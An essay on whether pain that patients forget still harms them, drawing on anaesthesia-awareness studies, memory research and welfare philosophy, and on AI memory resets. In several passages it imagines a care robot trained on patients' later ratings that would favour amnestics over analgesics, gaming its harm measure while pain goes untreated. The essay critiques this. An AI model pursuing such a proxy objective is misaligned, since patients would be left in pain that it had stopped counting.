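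*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, gives much higher figures from a meta-analysis of 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (35%) responded at some point. The pooled estimates were 20% while patients were going under and 31% once they were fully anaesthetised. The risk in ordinary practice is probably lower, because many of the studies were of low quality and, according to *Making brain monitoring routine*, another 2026 paper, forearm studies often kept the dose low on purpose. The two large studies of routine care are a better guide, at least to the minutes after intubation.

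It is less certain whether the patients who squeezed were suffering. Lennertz and colleagues also read nonsense statements to their patients. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense, so a squeeze is not always a response to the command.

Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, raises the broader doubt that the forearm technique might create some of the wakefulness it detects. Patients in forearm studies hardly ever use the free hand to raise the alarm, and move it only when told to. Lightly anaesthetised patients who have had no blocker may jerk or grimace during surgery, but in two studies with 300 such patients, none obeyed a spoken command. Pandit suggests that paralysis itself arouses the brain, because the brain sends a signal to move and gets no feedback that the body has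 moved. This theory would offer little reassurance about ordinary surgical patients on a blocker, because they have no free arm and so would be even more aroused.

A patient who squeezes twice to report pain seems to have understood a question and chosen an answer, which a reflex cannot do. That is fairly good evidence of pain, though the patient cannot confirm it later. A lack of response is weaker evidence that the patient feels nothing. The 2026 review of anaesthetic mechanisms describes volunteers on ketamine who were unresponsive but later reported vivid experiences.

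### Complaints that patients forget

A grimace during surgery is weaker evidence of consciousness than squeezing a hand on request, because movement during surgery comes largely from reflexes in the spinal cord and can occur without consciousness. Speech is harder to dismiss as a reflex. Propofol often burns as it enters the vein, and *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* (Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues, 2026) compared how 1,043 patients at a Brussels hospital reacted to the injection with what they remembered the next day. About 65% reacted, for example by grimacing, complaining or pulling the hand away. Only 9.8% remembered any pain, but those who did typically rated it 7 out of 10.

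The reactions barely predicted who would remember pain. Of the patients who remembered pain, 68% had reacted, compared with 65% of the others. Bellouni and colleagues suggest that many of the reactions were reflexes, and that patients lost consciousness before a memory could form. A reflex is a plausible explanation for a hand that pulls away, but less so for the 130 patients who complained out loud, 116 of whom remembered no pain the next day. Very few patients had taken midazolam beforehand, so it cannot explain most of the forgetting.

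About a third of the patients who remembered pain had shown no reaction. A care robot that estimated pain from faces and movements would have missed their pain.

Bellouni and colleagues accept that doctors should generally avoid causing pain, but suggest that what patients recall may matter more to them than a passing reaction. They ask whether hospitals need to prevent injection pain for everyone or could concentrate on the patients most likely to remember it. A hospital that concentrated on those patients would in effect be adopting a memory-based objective, even without AI. The study's data cannot show whether the pain is bad for the patients who forget it.

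Studies of amnesia do not always test memory for pain. In *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children*, Viana, Moterane and colleagues (2021) studied 35 children aged three to six who had a filling after taking midazolam, with or without ketamine. Just before treatment, the dentist showed each child a toy frog. About an hour and a half later, 29 of the 35 (83%) showed no memory of the frog, and the researchers classed them as having amnesia for the procedure. But a child who has forgotten the toy may still remember the drilling. The children had also received a local anaesthetic, so there may have been little pain to forget.

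Other evidence from the same children suggests that their amnesia was patchier. Parents and other carers thought that only 18 of 34 children had forgotten the treatment. A week later, the researchers interviewed 28 of the children using a picture book about a visit to the dentist. Some insisted that nobody had treated their teeth, but others remembered the visit in detail. One of them had told her family that the dentist put a "pool" in her tooth, meaning the rubber sheet that keeps a tooth dry.

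### What the drugs leave behind

People can also retain traces of an event they cannot describe. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which a person can bring to mind, from implicit memory, which shows only in later behaviour. To test for implicit memory, researchers might play the word "coffee" to an anaesthetised patient and later ask for the first word beginning with "cof" that comes to mind. Patients who heard the word may choose it more often than other people, without knowing why.

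*Implicit Memory and Anesthesia* (Linassi, Obert and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 such studies, which covered 3,906 patients in 119 groups. The studies found implicit memory in 43 of the groups, or 36%. A group could count even if only some of its members had such memories, so the share of patients who had them may differ from 36%. The results don't show that anyone was conscious, because a word that a person never consciously heard can still influence their later choices. The studies tested memory for words and facts rather than for pain.

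Groups given a benzodiazepine, the drug family that includes midazolam, before general anaesthesia were less likely to show implicit memory. But Wang, Sun and Liang describe an experiment in which people on midazolam did much worse on a test of explicit memory while their implicit memory held up. Deep sedation appears to abolish both. So at lighter doses, the drug can remove the part of a memory that a patient could report but leave a part that still affects their behaviour.

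Surgery can also trigger the release of stress hormones such as noradrenaline, even during anaesthesia, if the patient has not had enough opioid. Linassi and colleagues suggest that these hormones could strengthen implicit memories of unpleasant events by acting on the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. In the forearm study by Sanders and colleagues, half of the patients who responded showed signs of this bodily arousal, compared with 2.4% of the rest. *Machines, mathematics, and modules*, a 2024 review, argues that general anaesthesia reduces awareness without completely blocking the processing of pain. Although a hormone surge is not a feeling, it means that an unconscious patient's body may still be responding to an operation the patient will never recall.

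The best-known evidence that pain can have effects without explicit memory comes from babies. For *Effect of neonatal circumcision on pain response during subsequent routine vaccination* (1997), Taddio, Katz and colleagues filmed 87 boys at their vaccinations at four or six months. Boys who had been circumcised with a placebo cream cried for longer and showed more signs of pain than uncircumcised boys, and those circumcised with an anaesthetic cream fell in between. Parents had decided whether to circumcise their sons, so the families may have differed in other ways, and no drug caused the babies' forgetting. But if pain has similar effects in adults given amnestics, 5 units would be too low a figure for the burns patient's later distress.

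### When patients remember

Sometimes the amnesia fails, and a patient remembers being awake during an operation. Linassi and colleagues put the rate at 0.1–0.2%. The UK's Fifth National Audit Project, the largest study of the problem, found much lower rates, according to Pandit: 1 in 8,000 anaesthetics with a neuromuscular blocker and 1 in 136,000 without one. The audit counted cases that patients had reported to staff, whereas studies with higher figures usually interview every patient.

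Some operations carry more risk than others. For *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section*, Sobot Novakovic, Cuk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 1,161 women after caesareans in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and 12 of them (1.03%) remembered something from the time under anaesthesia. *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams* (Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa, 2024) reports a rate of 0.3%, or one patient, in a mixed group of 300 adults in Oman. All of these rates are well below the 5–11% of patients who responded to commands after intubation. The studies covered different patients and stages of surgery, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most episodes of connected consciousness leave nothing the patient can recount.

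Awareness can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition in which people relive a frightening event and avoid reminders of it. In the UK audit, only patients who had received a blocker suffered psychological trauma, and the paralysis distressed them more than any pain did. Pandit explains that pain was at least familiar, whereas being unable to move made patients feel entombed.

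How often PTSD follows awareness during surgery is uncertain because so few patients are available to study. *Posttraumatic stress disorder in aware patients from the B-Aware trial* (Leslie, Chan and colleagues, 2010) reports on seven such patients, traced several years after their surgery. Five of them met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 3 of 25 similar patients who had not been aware. The difference is striking, but with only seven people in the aware group, the true rate could be far from 71%.

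According to Pandit, patients who respond in forearm studies do not develop anxiety afterwards, even when they recall the commands. Amnesia therefore may not be the reason that those who recall nothing do well. They could move a hand and had someone talking to them, and some may not have been suffering in the first place.

### Weakening a memory that has already formed

As of 2026, no drug can delete a chosen event from a person's memory. Researchers have had more success weakening the fear that goes with a memory. The idea behind this work came from a rat experiment by Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), reported in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They taught rats to fear a tone, played it again at least a day later, and injected the amygdala with a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The rats lost much of their fear.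 Without the replayed tone, the same injection had no such effect. The researchers concluded that recalling a memory makes it unstable for a while, and that the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation.

Human studies have mostly used propranolol, a common heart drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, gave volunteers electric shocks while showing them a picture of a spider. The next day, they took propranolol or a placebo before seeing the picture again. On the third day, the picture no longer made the propranolol group startle more strongly, but they still knew it had come with a shock. Later attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results.

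Clinical trials have also had mixed results. In *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, Brunet, Saumier and colleagues (2018) gave 60 adults with long-standing PTSD propranolol or a placebo before they recalled their trauma in weekly sessions for up to six weeks. The propranolol group improved more. Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues (2021) published a similar French trial with 66 patients, in which both groups improved by about the same amount overall. Neither trial was intended to make patients forget what had happened to them.

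Two other experiments came closer to removing the content of a memory. Kroes, Tendolkar and colleagues (2014), in *An electroconvulsive therapy procedure impairs reconsolidation of episodic memories in humans*, studied depressed patients having electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors trigger a brief seizure under anaesthesia. The patients learned two illustrated stories, and a week later the researchers reminded them of one just before the treatment. A day after the treatment, the patients remembered that story much less well than the other. Galarza Vallejo, Kroes and colleagues (2019) used propofol instead of a seizure and found a weaker effect, mainly on the emotional part of the story. Both methods require a hospital, an anaesthetist and a reminder at the right moment, and the experiments tested only memories of slide shows that the patients had seen days before.

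## Whether forgotten pain is bad for the person who felt it

A patient who complains aloud during a procedure and remembers nothing the next day was probably in pain. We cannot learn from drug trials whether that pain was bad for the patient. Doctors who tell nervous patients that they won't remember anything seem to assume that forgetting makes the pain matter less.

The main theories of welfare do not support the idea that forgetting a pain makes it harmless. Hedonists judge how bad a pain is by its length and intensity, and forgetting changes neither. On desire theory, the pain is bad because the person badly wants it to stop while it is happening and does not get what they want. Objective-list theorists can count pain among the things that are bad for people. The view that forgotten pain is harmless requires a less common theory, on which a pain counts only if the person remembers it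 or still minds it. Support for such a theory comes mostly from people's reactions to imagined cases, the best known of which is by the English philosopher Derek Parfit.

### Parfit's hospital case

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where he needs an operation. It is safe but extremely painful, because he must cooperate with the surgeon and so cannot have an anaesthetic. Afterwards, a drug removes the patient's memory of the last few hours. Parfit cannot tell whether he has had his operation yet, and the nurse is unsure which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He finds that he hopes he had the ten-hour operation, although his life would then contain nine more hours of agony.

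Philosophers call this preference future bias. A future-biased person would rather have pains in the past and pleasures in the future, and an absolutely future-biased person gives past pains no weight.

Parfit was relieved when the nurse told him he had escaped the hour of pain this afternoon, even though the drug follows both operations and he would have forgotten that hour too. If forgetting made pain harmless, he would have had no reason to dread the hour or to be relieved at escaping it. If his relief makes sense, then a pain he is going to forget is still worth avoiding, and his forgetting the ten hours does not show that they don't matter.

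Being glad that a pain is over is also different from judging that it did no harm. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, point out that people often wish they had never had to go through a painful dental procedure, even when it did their teeth good. Parfit took no position on whether future bias is rational. He included the drug so that any pain of remembering would not complicate the comparison between past and future pain.

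The bias may come from how people imagine events. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias*, a recent experimental paper, describes evidence that people feel less and pay less attention when they imagine an event in the past than when they imagine the same event in the future. If that explains Parfit's relief, it casts doubt on the relief as a guide to value, because the operation hurt as much yesterday as it would have hurt tomorrow. The rival explanation is that dreading a pain is worse than remembering it, which would make the preference sensible. The paper's results suggest that this explains at most some people's preferences.

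### What people prefer for themselves

Dan Weijers, a philosopher at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, gave versions of the case to students there and in California. In a 2016 blog post, *Privileging our future hedonic states*, he reported that 73% preferred the ten forgotten hours of pain to the hour still to come, and that 84% did in a version without the drug. But he also reported that 88% wanted a relative to have the shorter pain, even if it was still to come. Weijers found these answers contradictory.

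His later slides, *What's going on with Parfit's surgery cases?* (2019), show that the 84% came from a different question. It followed a second case of Parfit's, in which the patient either suffered for five hours yesterday or suffered for two hours yesterday and has one more to come today. The slides also add new versions:

| Patient | Longer pain, already over | Shorter pain, not yet over | Drug removes the memory? | Preferred the longer pain |
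|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 10 hours yesterday | 1 hour today | Yes | 71% of 91 |
| Oneself | 5 hours yesterday | 2 hours yesterday, 1 today | No | 84% of 67 |
| Oneself | 10 hours yesterday | 1 hour today | Apparently not | 28% of 79 |
| One's mother | 5 hours yesterday | 2 hours yesterday, 1 today | No | 81% of 74 |
| One's mother | 10 hours yesterday | 1 hour today | No | 9% of 100 |

Most of the contradiction disappears when the questions about oneself and one's mother match. Asked to choose between ten hours of past pain and one hour of future pain without the drug, most people wanted the shorter pain both for themselves and for their mothers. When the pain was split over two days, most wanted the longer pain for both. Weijers suspects that people counted painful episodes instead of adding up the hours.

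He also thinks the drug explains why 71% accepted ten hours of past pain in the first row and only 28% did in the third. In his view, forgetting makes it seem to people as if the past pain never happened, while they would still have to go through the future pain. He may be right, but the third question was also shorter and simpler, and different students answered it. None of the questions about mothers seems to have included the drug, so they don't show what people want for a relative who will forget.

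One study supports the idea that memory matters. In *Past-future preferences for hedonic goods and the utility of experiential memories*, Lee, Shardlow and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine that they had just had an illness that causes memory loss. They had either received ten very painful treatments while ill or would receive one the following week. If the memories were gone for good, most adults hoped they had had the ten past treatments. If the memories were about to come back, adults had no clear preference.

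This result may mean that people gave the past pain itself less weight because they had forgotten it, or that they were simply avoiding ten bad memories. Shardlow and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by holding the timing constant. They asked 325 adults to imagine a brain disease that requires one of two equally effective treatments. The first involves an hour of intense pain, which the patient forgets at first but remembers from the next morning. The second involves ten hours of intense pain, which the patient never remembers.

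When both treatments were still in the future, only 19 of 163 people (12%) preferred the ten forgotten hours. When the treatment was over and people were waiting to hear which one they had received, 33 of 81 (41%) hoped for the ten hours. When the treatment was over but the researchers asked a third group which patient they would rather be, 22 of 81 (27%) chose the ten hours.

The low figure for future treatment is hard to explain if people think forgotten pain is harmless. Shardlow and colleagues caution that people may have been avoiding dread of the longer treatment rather than the pain itself. But someone who thought the ten hours would do no harm should have had little reason to dread them.

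A second experiment, with 89 adults, repeated the question about news of past treatment and let people express no preference. Forty-two preferred the remembered hour, 29 the ten forgotten hours, and 18 neither. The researchers then asked how much longer the preferred treatment would have to be before people changed their minds. Among the 29 who had preferred to forget, about 60% switched by the time the forgotten pain reached 25 hours, so it evidently mattered to them. About a quarter of these 29, or 8% of the whole sample, would not have switched even at 100 hours. They are the only participants who clearly treated forgotten pain as if it did not matter.

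Some people at the other extreme valued the memory itself. About a quarter of the 42 who preferred the remembered hour would still have preferred it if both treatments had lasted ten hours. An objective that always treats a painful memory as bad would misrepresent these people's preferences.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Shardlow and colleagues borrow two standpoints from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. A person taking the future-facing standpoint asks what would be best from now on, while a person taking the whole-life standpoint asks which life is better, counting everything in it. Parfit's relief is future-facing, while the people who preferred the remembered hour because it meant less pain in total took the whole-life standpoint.

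The care robot chooses the drug in the morning, before the procedure. At that point, the future-biased and time-neutral standpoints agree about the pain, because even an absolutely future-biased patient gives full weight to pain in the next hour. Future bias therefore provides no argument for choosing the amnestic over the analgesic. By evening, the pain is over and makes no difference to the robot's next choice from either standpoint.

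The future-facing and whole-life standpoints give different answers when developers train a robot on the patient's evening rating of a decision made that morning. The robot learns from a future-facing patient's verdict on pain that is over and applies the lesson to pain still to come. In Shardlow and colleagues' first experiment, judging the decision later raised support for the forgotten treatment from 12% to 41%. An AI that acts for someone else should assess its past decisions from the whole-life standpoint, because otherwise it would stop counting each pain it caused as soon as the patient stopped feeling it.

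People may also be more likely to take the whole-life view when they can do something about a pain. *Why are people so darn past biased?* describes a study in which people imagined being an astronaut who receives a hated meal on one day of a ten-year voyage. The astronaut wakes up unsure whether the meal came yesterday or will come tomorrow. In an earlier study, where people answered by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, most wanted the meal to be in the past. In this study, people answered by moving a slider between the two options, and 69% of the 49 who considered the hated meal wanted it to be tomorrow.

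The researchers suggest that moving the slider made people feel that they were deciding when the meal would come and could prepare for it, perhaps by saving some of today's food. Parfit's patient can only wait for the nurse. For comparison, the researchers describe another hospital patient, who forgets to take a pill eight hours before surgery. The hospital refuses to postpone the operation by a day, and it hurts ten times as much as it would have with the pill. Few such patients would be content merely because the pain was over.

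The sample was small, and the researchers excluded about a third of participants, mostly for not answering the questions. The explanation is also a guess, because nobody asked participants whether they felt in control. Still, it fits the robot's position better than Parfit's case does, since the robot is there to influence how much the patient suffers.

Evidence about what people want for others is mixed. In Weijers's simple version, 91% wanted their mothers to have the shorter pain, but *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* cites a study in which people were future-biased about other people's pains too. Some patients may also sincerely prefer ten hours of pain they will forget to one hour they will remember. The robot can find out by asking them in the morning, before they forget.

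### Whether to fear a pain one will forget

In *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, the philosopher Vanessa Carbonell argues that patients have no less reason to fear a painful procedure if a drug will make them forget it, because the amnesia comes after the pain. She thinks three mistakes might explain why many of us feel otherwise.

One reason people discount forgotten pain is a mistaken view of personal identity. A patient might think of the person on the operating table as somebody else, because no memory will connect the two. In Shardlow and colleagues' second experiment, 10 of the 29 people who preferred the forgotten pain gave as their main reason that, if they couldn't remember it, "in some sense it didn't happen to me." But the patient on the table remembers the morning, knows why they are there, and expects to go home. Even if they were a different person, the robot would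 not be excused, because it would have hurt somebody who existed for only an hour and whose consent nobody had sought.

When people try to imagine a procedure they will forget, another easy mistake is to imagine waking up afterwards with no bad memories, which is pleasant to anticipate, instead of the procedure itself.

The third mistake Carbonell identifies is in how people predict future experiences from past evidence. Suppose the burns patient has had five dressing changes on the amnestic and remembers no pain. The patient may conclude that the sixth will not hurt. But because the drug removes memories, the patient would remember no pain whether or not the first five had hurt, so the lack of remembered pain is almost no evidence about the sixth. The ward's notes of how often the patient cried out would be better evidence.

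The argument is convincing about the pain itself, but a patient can still reasonably be less afraid overall. People also fear what comes after a bad procedure, such as nightmares, and an effective amnestic gives them less reason to. A doctor can truthfully tell a patient that the procedure probably won't trouble them afterward, but it would be misleading to say that there is nothing to fear because they will forget it. Carbonell similarly thinks that her argument bears on how doctors should speak to anxious patients, and on whether some procedures are justified at all.

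### Thresholds for harm

Doctors nevertheless allow some forgotten pain every day. Under conscious sedation, a patient having a broken bone set may wince or cry out and soon afterwards remember nothing. In *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, Salis and Brenna (2022) try to explain why this can be acceptable by dividing pain into two kinds. Phenomenal pain is the immediate physical experience, such as the feeling of stubbing a toe. Abstract pain is everything else in the experience of pain, including remembering it, being upset by it and avoiding whatever caused it. Analgesics treat phenomenal pain, and amnestics treat abstract pain by preventing the patient from remembering the experience.

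Salis and Brenna use the word "harm" only for a lasting fall in well-being below the level that a rational person in that position could reasonably accept. If every pain counted as a harm, they argue, a doctor who had sworn to do no harm could not give a vaccination. The threshold differs by kind of pain and from person to person, and nobody can state it precisely. Severe phenomenal pain can cross it through the body, for example by raising blood pressure enough to cause a stroke. Abstract pain can cross it through lasting psychological effects, as when a traumatised patient later refuses an operation they need.

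This could justify conscious sedation. The doctor gives enough analgesic to keep phenomenal pain just below the level at which it would damage the body, then adds an amnestic so that the remaining pain does not become abstract pain. Because opioids can slow breathing and cause dependence, a lower dose may reduce the overall risk to the patient. Salis and Brenna know of no setting in which doctors use an amnestic without any analgesia, and they think doctors are right not to.

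The weak point in Salis and Brenna's definition of harm is the word "lasting". Suppose the burns patient's pain stays at 8 out of 10 for an hour. The robot controls the patient's blood pressure with one drug and blood sugar with another, and an amnestic prevents any memory. Salis and Brenna consider such treatments and accept that phenomenal pain might then cause no harm directly. On their definition, an hour of agony that left no trace would not be a harm, and the robot could still have a perfect record.

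Salis and Brenna do not think doctors may therefore ignore such pain. Doctors have an ethical obligation to relieve severe pain when they can foresee it, and Salis and Brenna call relieving pain that does no bodily damage "a purely ethical imperative." A doctor can act on that duty as well as the duty to avoid harm, but a robot instructed only to minimise harm, as Salis and Brenna define it, would have no duty to relieve such pain. The comparative account of harm avoids this problem because an hour of pain at 8 leaves the patient worse off, in at least one respect, than an hour at 2 would have, even if it has no lasting effect.

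### Feeling a pain and being able to think about it

A 2014 debate in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* was about what makes pain harmful to a patient who wakes up during surgery. The debate depended on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if being in it feels like something. Information is access conscious if the person is aware of it in a way that makes it available for reasoning and, typically, for reporting.

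The philosopher Walter Glannon had argued that phenomenal consciousness is what matters here, because only something felt can hurt. Levy (2014), in *The harm of intraoperative awareness*, accepted that felt pain may be bad in itself and that people may need to feel pain before they can suffer from it emotionally. But he suggested that access consciousness may matter more. One of his examples was pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people with certain kinds of brain damage say they feel pain but do not mind it. If the feeling alone made pain harmful, their indifference would be puzzling.

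Glannon (2014), in *Intraoperative awareness*, replied that midazolam may have a similar effect by calming sedated patients, but that their pain could still have a felt quality. He also thought that telling which kind of consciousness a patient had would require knowing how active the underlying brain networks were.

This disagreement matters less for forgotten pain than it might seem, because neither philosopher's view requires the patient to be able to think about the pain the next morning. A patient who squeezes a hand twice to report pain feels it and has the information available at the time, and the amnestic removes it only from later thought. The two philosophers would be more likely to disagree about a barely conscious patient who felt something but couldn't notice or report it. Levy's example suggests that not minding a pain makes it less bad. If midazolam has that effect, it reduces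 suffering during the procedure whether or not the patient remembers it.

According to Salis and Brenna, the anaesthetist Andrew Davidson observed in the same debate that a perfect amnestic is not entirely hypothetical, because infants and people with dementia may be unable to form long-term memories. Salis and Brenna add the patient H.M., who lost that ability when surgeons removed tissue from both sides of his brain to treat his epilepsy. If forgetting made pain harmless, it would be acceptable for a nurse to set a broken wrist for any of these people without pain relief, but doing so would be cruel.

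The infant example is the least decisive, because early pain may have effects that outlast the memory of it, as the study of circumcised boys suggested. A woman with advanced dementia who breaks her wrist in the last week of her life is a clearer case. She will forget the pain within hours, and it will have little time to affect her later, but she still needs pain relief.

Davidson also noted that doctors who use conscious sedation act on the belief that some pain is permissible if the patient forgets it. This is true, but people often permit things they regard as bad. A doctor may accept a few minutes of moderate pain because deeper sedation would be riskier, while still believing that the pain is bad for the patient.

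The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a more extreme drug in a 1978 essay about whether a computer could feel pain. He combined curare, which paralyses the muscles without dulling pain, with an amnestic that leaves experience unaffected for some hours and then erases all memory of those hours. A patient given the mixture would feel every cut but be unable to move or cry out. Afterwards, the patient would have no complaint and could not tell from memory whether the surgeon had used a general anaesthetic.

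Dennett expected most people to reject this mixture as a substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer. It removes the behaviour, the memory and the report, so anyone who rejects it on the patient's behalf must care about what the patient feels during surgery. He then asked how we know that ordinary anaesthetics do not work the same way. The forearm studies give a partial answer, since most patients do not respond to commands but a minority do.

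### How much of the harm forgetting removes

The best case for discounting forgotten pain is that much of what is bad about a painful procedure happens before or after the pain. Shardlow and colleagues cite experiments in which some people chose a stronger pain immediately over a milder one later, to avoid the wait. Memories of the pain can distress people for years and keep them away from treatment. If an amnestic prevents all this, it prevents a great deal of harm, though the argument does not claim that the pain itself is harmless.

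The burns ward example illustrates how large the discount might be. With no drug, the patient felt 80 units of distress during the procedure and 40 from remembering it. Suppose that remembering one dressing change also causes 60 units of dread before the next. A perfect amnestic would remove 100 of the 180 units, so it could be a better choice than a weak analgesic whose only effect was to take 30 units off the procedure.

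But the 80 units would remain, and the argument gives no reason to count them as zero. Even if pain is bad in the moment only because the sufferer is afraid, wonders how long it will go on and remembers the last few minutes of it, a sedated patient has enough short-term memory to have those thoughts during the procedure. The amnestic erases them only later. Some people do think living with the memories is worse than the pain. In Shardlow and colleagues' second experiment, 12 of those who had preferred to forget chose a further reason, and eight picked the statement that lasting memories would stay with them, which was worse than more hours of forgotten pain. But none picked the statement that such memories are more intense than the pain itself, and the original pain is not harmless just because a lasting memory of it would be worse.

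Pain in a dying patient's last hour will leave no memory, cause no later dread and keep nobody away from a future appointment. If pain were bad only because of those effects, this pain would not be worth treating. Doctors give morphine in the last hour because the pain is bad while it lasts, and an hour of pain on the burns ward is bad for the same reason. A harm-avoidance objective should credit the amnestic with the distress it prevents, but still count the pain the patient felt.

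### Resetting an AI's memory in case it suffers

Tkachenko (2024) proposes using amnesia to protect AI systems from possible silent suffering. The argument starts from the lack of any reliable test for consciousness. A large language model might have some rudimentary experience, and the tedious tasks that people give it might make that experience very unpleasant. Tkachenko suggests blocking the system's access to its stored memories or resetting them regularly. A past experience can affect an agent now only through the agent's memory, Tkachenko argues, so a reset should reduce any suffering that comes from memories. It should also interrupt the continuous sense of self that makes such suffering more likely. Developers could do this without first establishing whether the system is conscious.

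Resetting an AI's memory treats what Salis and Brenna call abstract pain, but not phenomenal pain. How much that would help depends on where the suffering comes from. Suppose that each task causes an AI 2 units of distress, plus 1 unit for every earlier task it remembers. A hundred tasks without a reset would cause 5,150 units. Resetting the memory after every ten tasks would reduce this to 650, and resetting it after every task would reduce it to 200. If tedium builds up in this way, resets would prevent most of it. But no schedule of resets could bring the total below 200, because the tasks themselves cause that much distress. If an AI found each task unpleasant but did not get wearier with repetition, resetting its memory would not reduce its distress.

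The appeal to an interrupted sense of self has the same difficulty as Carbonell's first mistake. If a reset ended one subject and began another, the 200 units would be spread over a hundred short-lived subjects instead of one lasting subject, and the total would be no smaller. Tkachenko would have to mean that a subject without a past suffers less at each moment. This is possible, but H.M. and people with dementia give little reason to assume it, since they can plainly be in pain.

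A reset could also make the suffering harder to discover. The man with two toasters went on using the bad one because he never remembered the shock. An AI that forgot each unpleasant task could not report that one kind was consistently worse, so its developers might go on assigning that kind. They could reduce this problem by asking the AI about each task before the reset and keeping records outside the system.

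*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes avoiding the problem by building AI that is not conscious. Such a system would have no bad moments to forget, so the approach resembles a general anaesthetic more than an amnestic. The paper argues for a field-wide agreement to pursue such designs, partly because many companies and users will never admit that a model might be conscious. Unlike a memory reset, this approach requires developers to know which designs are conscious. Tkachenko proposed resets because there is no test for this.

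## Whether people can be harmed by what they never feel

Patients who forget a pain have at least felt it, but some people never feel what is done to them, such as the collector whose coin is stolen from the bank and the unconscious patient whom a clinician examines without consent. If experientialism is true, neither of them has been harmed, however badly they were treated.

The philosopher James Griffin gave the principle behind this verdict its usual name, the experience requirement. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, explains its appeal by saying that an event that leaves someone's experience unchanged does not seem to "touch" that person. But Bramble admits that hedonism, the main theory built on this thought, has few defenders left. Most philosophers think a handful of examples have refuted it.

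### Betrayal, deception and the machine

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, disputes the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the saying were true, a man whose friends betrayed him, mocked him behind his back and despised him while being polite to his face would suffer no misfortune as long as he never felt the effects. Nagel thinks people who discover a betrayal are unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. Experientialists have to say instead that the betrayal is bad because discovering it makes people unhappy, which leaves it unclear why the discovery should upset anyone.

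Nagel adds that a person's condition at one moment often doesn't reveal a misfortune. He imagines an intelligent adult who suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mental state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but we pity him because of who he was and what he could have been. This case is easier for experientialists to explain than the betrayal, because the injury has greatly changed the man's experience. A hedonist can compare his present contentment with the decades of work, love and conversation he would otherwise have enjoyed. The betrayed man's experience is the same as it would have been with loyal friends, so a hedonist who makes the same comparison finds no loss.

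The most famous example comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, unaware of the machine. Nozick expected most people to refuse to spend their lives this way. As *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) summarizes the argument, hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for a person, but plugging in would not be best, so hedonism is false. Roger Crisp, an Oxford philosopher and one of hedonism's few defenders, told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish."

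Nozick's machine gives its users better experiences than they would have had outside it, so anyone who judges the case has to weigh pleasure against reality. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman removes that complication. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes him, the businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In fact, all of them are deceiving him for their own gain. We compare his life with one that feels exactly the same to him but in which the love and respect are real. The argument against experientialism is then:

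1. If only what affects people's experience can affect their welfare, two lives that feel exactly the same throughout are equally good for the people who live them.
2. The deceived businessman's life is worse for him than the life that feels the same but in which his family loves him.
3. Therefore, something that does not affect people's experience can affect their welfare.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise merely spells out what experientialism means, so experientialists have to reject the second.

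Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, adapts Crisp's version of the experience machine, which covers a whole life. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Scientists put her twin sister, Polly, in a machine at birth, and Polly has all of Molly's experiences without doing anything Molly does. Hawkins prefers this version because nobody has to decide whether to enter a machine, so fear of a malfunction or reluctance to leave one's friends should not affect the answer. But this version may also weaken the argument. Bramble finds it much more plausible that the twins' lives are equally good than that somebody halfway through an ordinary life would do best to plug in.

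### Whether the victim is wronged but not harmed

Experientialists can agree with Nagel that betrayal is bad and that its victims are right to be upset, while denying that it is a harm. The businessman's wife has broken her promises and taken advantage of his trust, which wrongs him whether or not it affects his welfare. If he finds out, that wrong gives him good reason to be unhappy. This answers Nagel's question about why the discovery hurts without assuming any earlier loss of welfare. People also get angry about injustices to strangers, and their anger need not be about a loss of their own welfare.

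We can test this reply with a case that has no wrongdoer. Suppose a woman's son has emigrated, and she often thinks happily of his new life. He dies in a landslide, and she dies in her sleep an hour before the news would have reached her. Nobody has wronged her, so anyone who believes her life went worse than she knew must be making a judgment about her welfare. An experientialist will say that the misfortune was entirely the son's. Many people will probably feel less sure about the mother than about the businessman. If so, part of what troubles us about the businessman is how his family treats him.

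In a 1994 essay, Kagan tentatively suggested that the businessman's life could go worse without the businessman himself being worse off, because facts about other people's attitudes do not change anything in him. This would explain why both sides find their own verdict obvious. Developers would still have to choose whether "harm" in a harm-avoidance objective means damage to a person or to a person's life.

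### Whether betrayal stays out of experience

Another reply is that people cannot really imagine a betrayal with no effects. Affairs come to light, and colleagues who despise someone tend to show it. A reader who hears about the businessman may be reacting to the risk that he will find out, even though the example rules this out. People do find such instructions hard to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment with Nozick's machine in which about a third of those who refused to plug in gave reasons the scenario had excluded, such as the chance that the machine would break down.

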